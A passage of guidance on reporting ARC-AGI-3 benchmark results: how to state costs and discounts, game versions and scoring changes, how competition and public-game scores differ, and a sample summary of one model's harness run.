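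Researchers should explain how they calculated the costs they report. Lehmann and colleagues price Rodionov's two GPT-5.6 Sol runs with verification at about $2,700 and $3,100, after large discounts for text the model had already processed. At the lower discount rate Rodionov saw in other tests, the same runs would cost about $13,600 and $15,500. Stated spending limits can also mislead. ARC Prize's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but its published costs for Astra range from $17,332 to $49,791.

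Finally, the report has to name the set of games and their version. ARC Prize updated 15 of the 25 public games on the day it changed the scoring rules, so older scores may come from different games and a different formula. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, while GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter. These scores don't measure the same thing, because the competition has its own private games and the winning systems can run offline.

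A short paragraph can cover all of this, as in this example for Tycho's best result. Claude Opus 5 played each of the 25 public games once, after the researchers had used five of them to develop the harness. It received the grid, the available actions and any animation frames. It kept a searchable record and its own notes within each game but not between games, and it could write and run Python. It completed all 183 levels in 6,641 actions and scored 100.00 RHAE. Official replay confirmed the wins, and the estimated cost was $2,990.
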